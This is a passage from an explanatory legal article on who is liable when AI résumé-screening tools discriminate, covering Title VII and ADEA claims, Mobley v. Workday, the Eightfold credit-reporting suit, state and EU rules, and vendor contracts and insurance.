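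The database can't settle this argument because it leaves out the people a model helped. It also covers only disputes that reached a court, where a user needs accurate case law and may get only one chance. Routine contracts are a better use for a model. If the furniture maker's old offer-letter template contains a non-compete that California law voids, a model that copies the clause leaves the owner no worse off, and one that flags it helps. But if the owner is answering a lawsuit and the model gets the deadline wrong, the company could lose by default.

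The owner could also have a model draft the letter and pay a lawyer $350 for an hour to review it. American lawyers may agree to handle only part of a matter if the limit is reasonable and the client gives informed consent. The lawyer would owe the owner a duty of care for the review and should put the review's limits in writing, including whether it covers the overtime status and the restriction on later work.

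## Who answers when a screening tool discriminates

An applicant who suspects a screening tool discriminated against them has to work out whom to sue and what to prove, usually without knowing how the tool worked. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that there have been few lawsuits over these tools, partly because, according to experts, applicants don't know when employers use them. The employer is the obvious defendant, but since 2024 an American court has allowed applicants to sue a software company too.

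### What a rejected applicant has to prove

Suppose a company with 300 staff uses a screen that rejects everyone with a gap in employment. It screens a thousand women and a thousand men, and because of this rule it passes 28% of the women and 36% of the men. One of the women it rejects has a two-year gap and applied to be the bookkeeper.

Title VII covers the bookkeeper's claim because the company has at least 15 employees. The federal law on age discrimination applies to employers with at least 20. The furniture maker, with twelve employees, is too small for either law, but California's Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA) covers employers with five or more. Before suing under Title VII, the bookkeeper has to file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces it. The deadline is 180 days, or 300 in states with their own agency, so an applicant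 who learns about the screen a year later may be too late.

To prove disparate treatment, she must show that the company rejected her because she is a woman. An instruction to prefer men would be direct evidence. Without one, under *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), she can first show that she was qualified, that the company rejected her, and that it kept looking or hired a man. The company must then give a lawful reason for rejecting her, and she must persuade the court that the reason is a pretext. Her claim would probably fail at that point, because the company rejected men with gaps too.

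The legal outcome is less clear if a model marks down women's names without being instructed to. A paired audit could show that the name alone changed the decision, but the employer may not have known. No court seems to have decided whether a model's bias counts as the employer's intent. An employer that sees such an audit and keeps using the tool would have a much weaker defence.

A disparate impact claim does not require proof of intent. The bookkeeper has to identify the practice and show that it causes women to pass at a significantly lower rate than men. If the screen returned only a score whose elements she could not separate, Title VII would let the court treat the whole process as one practice. Hiring equal numbers of men and women would not be a defense, because the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result does not excuse a discriminatory step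 in the process.

An applicant who proves disparate impact could recover lost pay and legal fees, and the court could order the company to change its screening tool. She could recover punitive damages or damages for distress only if the discrimination was intentional, and Title VII caps those damages at $300,000 per person for the largest employers.

### Whether the job needs the rule

Once the bookkeeper has proved the disparity, the company must show that the gap rule is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The defence goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which a power company required a high-school diploma and test scores without showing that either was related to performance of the jobs.

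A company hiring a bookkeeper can easily defend requiring payroll experience if the job includes running payroll. To defend a rule against gaps in employment, it would need evidence that people with gaps make worse bookkeepers. An unexplained score from a language model may be harder to defend than either, given the lack of evidence that such scores predict job performance. A vendor's study of call-centre staff would do little to show that the scores predict how well bookkeepers perform.

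Even if the company proves its defence, the bookkeeper can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that meets the company's needs but that the company refuses to adopt. She might propose replacing the gap rule with a short bookkeeping test. Without the rule, 400 women and 400 men would pass the screen, and the company could then use the test to choose among them.

Software makes alternatives easy to find, because someone can rerun the same 2,000 applications without the rule in an afternoon. If the company did this before the lawsuit and kept the worse version, its records support the bookkeeper's case. But to run the comparison herself, she needs the applications and access to the software, which she normally gets only after a judge lets her case proceed.

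Older applicants have a weaker claim. Under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), an employer can defend a disparity by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and it doesn't have to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. The federal appeals courts based in Chicago and Atlanta have also held that the ADEA lets employees, but not applicants, sue for disparate impact.

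### The four-fifths rule and the federal retreat

The four-fifths rule does not decide any of these claims. Federal agencies adopted it in guidelines in 1978, mainly to help them judge which disparities deserved attention. Courts may consider it, but many give more weight to whether chance could explain the gap, and often treat a difference of two or three standard deviations as significant.

In the bookkeeper's case, the two approaches give the same result, because the ratio is below 0.80 and the gap is 3.8 standard deviations. But an employer with many thousands of applicants could pass the four-fifths rule and still face a strong claim, because even a small gap among that many people is rarely due to chance.

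Federal agencies have largely stopped bringing disparate-impact claims. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the EEOC also deleted its guidance on measuring the adverse impact of hiring software. In September 2025 the EEOC told its offices to close pending disparate-impact charges, leaving those workers to sue on their own. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a federal memo in June 2026 argued that disparate-impact enforcement contradicts Title VII.

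The order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so private plaintiffs keep their claims. But they lose the practical help of the EEOC, which can demand an employer's records before anyone sues and pay for statistical experts that a rejected applicant could not afford. State agencies can provide some of this help where state law covers disparate impact.

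The Supreme Court could do more than the President to end these claims. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, Justice Scalia suggested that disparate-impact law might be unconstitutional because it pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. Supporters of the law answer that requiring proof of intent would leave in place practices that exclude people unintentionally. The Court has not adopted Scalia's view. If it did, most claims against screening software would fail, because plaintiffs can rarely show that anyone meant the software to discriminate.

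### *Mobley v. Workday* and the vendor as agent

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. Starting in 2017, he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' websites that used software from Workday, a large HR technology company, and he says every application failed. He sent one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

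Federal discrimination laws bind employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor was neither. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because it did not find candidates for employers. But the laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated to its software the traditional employer's work of rejecting applicants or moving them forward.

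Judge Lin held that the delegated function matters, not whether a person or a program carries it out. She relied partly on a case in which a court held an outside administrator liable as the employer's agent for using mortality tables that gave men higher pension payments than women. Under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that made the same calculations.

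Judge Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer accepted that employers who knew nothing of this could not be liable for intentional discrimination. The judge reasoned that nobody would then be liable for it unless the vendor were liable as an agent.

Under this theory, a vendor is not liable as an agent if its software merely applies criteria the employer chose, like a spreadsheet the employer uses to sort applicants. Judge Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination, so the case is mostly about disparate impact.

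These rulings leave it unclear whether the developer of a general chatbot counts as an employer's agent. The furniture maker's owner delegated the choice of eight applicants to a model, which sounds like the function Judge Lin described. But the model's developer sold a general writing tool and never agreed to screen anybody, so calling the developer the owner's agent would stretch the theory. In practice, the 82 rejected applicants would sue the owner.

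### The age collective and the surviving claims

In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a nationwide collective action. People must opt in to a collective action, whereas a class action usually covers everyone who fits the definition unless they opt out. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) opens the collective to people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The software must also have either passed that result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically.

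Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, and hundreds of millions of people might join the case. Judge Lin answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". At this stage she required only substantial allegations that the applicants were in a similar position, and did not weigh evidence of bias.

In March 2026 the judge rejected Workday's argument that the ADEA's ban on disparate impact protects only existing employees. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2023), a running page on the lawsuit, lists a July 2026 ruling that Workday could not appeal the question immediately. A later appeal could still end the whole age claim, given how the courts in Chicago and Atlanta have ruled.

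Three more named plaintiffs have joined Mobley, and in June 2026 Judge Lin ruled on the latest version of their complaint. Maatman, Brown and Underwood go through that ruling claim by claim in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*.

| Claim against Workday | Position after the June 2026 ruling |
|---|---|
| Disparate impact on Black applicants and on women, under Title VII | Continues |
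| Disparate impact on applicants over 40, under the ADEA | Continues, with the preliminary collective |
| Disability discrimination, under the Americans with Disabilities Act | Continues |
| Race, sex and age discrimination, under California's FEHA | Continues |
| Disparate impact on Asian American applicants | Dismissed because the plaintiffs had no permission to add it |
| Workday's liability for screening its own job applicants | Struck out for the same reason |
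| Intentional race and age discrimination | Dismissed in 2024 |

The California ruling has the widest reach. Workday argued that FEHA could not protect applicants when both they and the jobs were outside California. Judge Lin allowed the claims because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. If higher courts agree, an applicant in Ohio could sue a California vendor under California law.

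One of the surviving disability claims resembles the bookkeeper's case. It alleges that the software can screen someone out because of medical leave or a work history that suggests treatment and recovery.

### Workday's case against a class

The plaintiffs are also asking for nationwide class actions over race, sex, age and disability, as BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reported in September. On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed that request and asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026) sets out the arguments in both filings.

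Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. It argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine its role job by job. The plaintiffs respond with the theory on which Judge Lin let the case proceed. They argue that they don't have to prove the software rejected anyone by itself, because a low score can influence the recruiter who makes the final decision. The experiment in which people closely followed a moderately biased shortlist supports them on this point.

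Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. The plaintiffs' declarations name 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. But people often apply through Workday many times. If about 19% of employers use a feature, someone who applies to 20 employers chosen at random has a 98% chance of applying to at least one that does. The plaintiffs would still need records showing that the feature scored that person's application.

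According to Workday, applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both groups of employers. That proves little in either direction, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. A useful comparison would show how often older and younger applicants succeeded at each kind of employer. Long strings of rejections are also weak evidence of bias. If every application had a 3% chance of success, about 5% of people who applied for 100 jobs would get none of them (0.97¹⁰⁰).

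The most serious problem for the age claim may be the data. Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the records they obtained do not include it, and gave no opinion on causation. In 2025 Judge Lin suggested that graduation years could serve as a proxy for age when identifying people to notify, but they may not be good enough to prove a disparity.

The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027 and seems to have made no further ruling by early December 2026. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) emphasises that the court has not decided whether the tools discriminate. Workday denies that they do and says its technology looks only at qualifications.

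The case may also offer little evidence about language models. Three features are in dispute. Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from the job posting and the application and grades the match as strong, good, fair or low. Spotlight measures how well an application fits the job, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. The court's orders describe AI and machine learning but not language models, and the collective includes people who applied as early as 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. The rulings on who is liable would still apply to a language model, because they depend on what the employer delegated.

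### Applicant scores as credit reports

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, another hiring platform, in California in January 2026 under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which also governs background checks. Their suit does not raise the question of bias. They allege that Eightfold collected data such as social media profiles, location and internet activity, and scored applicants from 0 to 5 on their likelihood of success. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that Eightfold allegedly labelled people "team player" or "introvert" before any person read their applications. Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) describes the scoring system as a proprietary large language model, so this case concerns such models more directly than Mobley's does.

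If the score is a "consumer report", applicants have rights that discrimination law does not give them. JD Supra's *Groundbreaking Lawsuit Tests Whether AI Hiring Tools Trigger FCRA Compliance* lists the rights to see, dispute and correct the information. An employer must also give applicants a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it. If such rules had covered the furniture maker's shortlist, an applicant could have found out that the model had misread their résumé.

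Plaintiffs don't have to show that the score was biased or wrong. According to National Law Review, a company that wilfully breaks the rules owes $100 to $1,000 per violation. One violation for each of 100,000 applicants would therefore cost $10 million to $100 million. The plaintiffs also want a court order to stop the practice, according to FindLaw.

Eightfold replies that it supplies software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) summarises the company's argument that the act does not cover software that analyses information applicants provide. That argument would be strong if Eightfold read only résumés, but weaker if it gathered data from elsewhere, which it denies. An employer that merely pastes résumés into a chatbot is doing something even less like a traditional background check.

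The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised in 2024 that the act covers such scores, then withdrew the advice in May 2025. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that a federal judge heard Eightfold's request to dismiss the case on 4 August 2026 and still had not ruled about a month later. No decision seems to have followed.

### Audits, notices and human review

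A few states and New York City have added rules specifically for hiring software. Epstein Becker Green describes most of the American rules in this table. Several dates have moved, and some duties have not yet started.

| Rule | Date of effect | Who is bound | Audit | Notice to applicants | Human review or explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Enforced since 5 July 2023 | Employers and employment agencies using the tools for jobs in the city | Yes, yearly and independent | Yes | No |
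| California, civil rights regulations | 1 October 2025 | Employers with at least five staff, and their agents | No, but testing counts as evidence | No | No |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | 1 January 2026 | Employers in Illinois | No | Yes | No |
| California, privacy regulations | 1 January 2027 | Larger businesses under the state's privacy law | Risk assessment | Yes | Opt-out or a documented exception, and an explanation on request |
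| Colorado, SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | Businesses using automated tools for important decisions | No | Yes | Disclosure duties, with detailed rules in draft |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | Liability rule 1 October 2026, notices 1 October 2027 | Employers using the tools | No, but testing counts as evidence | Yes | Notice must explain how the tool assesses data |
| EU, General Data Protection Regulation | 25 May 2018 | Organisations handling applicants' data | Impact assessment for high-risk uses | Yes | Both, for fully automated decisions |
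| EU, AI Act | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 | Vendors and employers | Vendor's conformity assessment | Yes | Both |

New York City is the only place on the list that requires an independent bias audit of hiring tools every year. The auditor calculates selection-rate ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer publishes a summary. The law does not require the tool to pass the audit, which does not cover age or disability. City rules limit the law to tools whose output largely determines the decision, so an employer can conclude that the law doesn't apply because its recruiters consider other factors.

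The state comptroller found in December 2025 that the city's enforcement had been "ineffective". *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) describes misrouted complaints and superficial reviews of the published audits. The city checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, but they are unlikely to deter companies if the city rarely checks for violations. The city has accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations.

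Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one, and has required them to tell applicants when they use AI. It is still unclear what the notice must contain, because the state published draft rules in May 2026 and withdrew them in June. A Texas law that took effect on the same day as the Illinois law prohibits only intentional discrimination.

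Colorado has retreated furthest, repealing its 2024 law before it took effect. The law would have required employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess their systems every year. xAI had sued to block it and can resume its challenge once Colorado adopts the final rules for the replacement.

In Connecticut, an employer can no longer defend against a discrimination claim by saying it used an automated tool. Judge Lin reached much the same result under federal law, so the rule adds less than it seems to. The notices due in 2027 are more demanding because they must give the tool's trade name, its purpose and the kinds of personal data it uses. Until the end of 2027, the state will let employers correct violations before it takes action.

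California's "robo bosses" bill, which the legislature passed in August 2026, concerns dismissal and discipline and would not apply to résumé screening. The furniture maker therefore mainly has to consider the civil rights regulations, which also require it to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years. If the owner has deleted the chat, the company may be unable to meet that requirement.

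### What European law adds

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives applicants some of what Kistler and Bhaumik ask for. Applicants can see the data an employer holds about them and have errors corrected. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect someone, and the regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An employer may make such decisions only under narrow exceptions, such as explicit consent, and must usually let the applicant contest the result and have a person review it.

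A German furniture maker that refused 82 people solely on the basis of a model's output would probably break this rule. Having a recruiter click "approve" would not necessarily make the refusals lawful. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* decision, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Workday's argument that its customers make the decisions would therefore be weaker in Europe, though the employer would often still be responsible, because vendors usually handle applicants' data on its behalf. In 2025, the court held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data.

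Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has loosened this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most automated decisions as long as people can learn about them, challenge them and get a human to intervene.

The EU's AI Act classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Vendors will have to manage risks, check their training data for bias, document the system and design it so that a person can oversee it. Employers will have to assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is being used. An applicant harmed by a decision can ask the employer to explain the system's part in it. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone these duties by 16 months, so for now European applicants depend mainly on the GDPR and on each country's discrimination law.

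### What contracts and insurance can shift

An employer can use its contract to make a vendor pay for some of the losses from a discriminatory screening tool, but not to avoid the applicant's claim. Judge Lin wrote in 2024 that, under American law, employers cannot escape liability for discrimination by delegating hiring to someone else. Under her reading, a vendor may be liable alongside the employer, and the applicant can choose whom to sue.

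The employer then depends on an indemnity, a promise by the vendor to cover certain losses. The indemnity matters because the Supreme Court held in *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981) that an employer has no federal right to make another wrongdoer share the cost of a Title VII judgment. But a court may not enforce even a written indemnity. In 2010 a federal appeals court refused to let a property owner pass its whole liability under disability and housing law to an architect, because owners would then have less reason to obey the law. A court could apply the same reasoning to an employer.

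Many vendors also cap what they will pay. Suppose an employer spends $40,000 a year on screening software and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. If a discrimination lawsuit costs $250,000 to defend and $600,000 to settle, the vendor covers at most $40,000 of the $850,000.

The contract can be more useful for getting information. Epstein Becker Green advise employers to check what the vendor promises about bias testing, whether it will cooperate with audits and how long it keeps data. The Workday case shows why employers need to settle these terms early. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday did not have to give the plaintiffs bias-testing data that its lawyers had prepared, because attorney-client privilege protected it. Facts about how the tools perform are not privileged merely because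 a lawyer studied them. Strydom explains that the court also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because the data belongs to the employers.

An employer may want to disclose its anti-bias testing, because California and Connecticut allow tribunals to consider it in the employer's favour. An employer that relies on a test in court will generally have to disclose it. An employer can manage this by running routine tests, keeping the results as ordinary business records, and asking lawyers for separate advice on them. It can then use the results in court, but it can't hide bad ones.

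Employment practices liability insurance covers discrimination claims by employees and usually by applicants. A policy with a $100,000 deductible would pay $750,000 of the $850,000, and the vendor's $40,000 would reduce the employer's share to $60,000. If the policy excluded claims involving AI, the employer would pay $810,000. Insurers have already added such exclusions to other kinds of liability policy, so employers should check for them at renewal.

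Insurance coverage also depends on the type of claim. California and New York do not allow insurance for an employer's own intentional discrimination, but insurers there can generally cover disparate impact claims. Policies may exclude claims under credit-reporting or privacy law, so they might not cover a suit like the one against Eightfold. They are also unlikely to cover fines for skipping the audit New York City requires, and an insurer cannot fix the screening tool if a judge orders the employer to stop using it.
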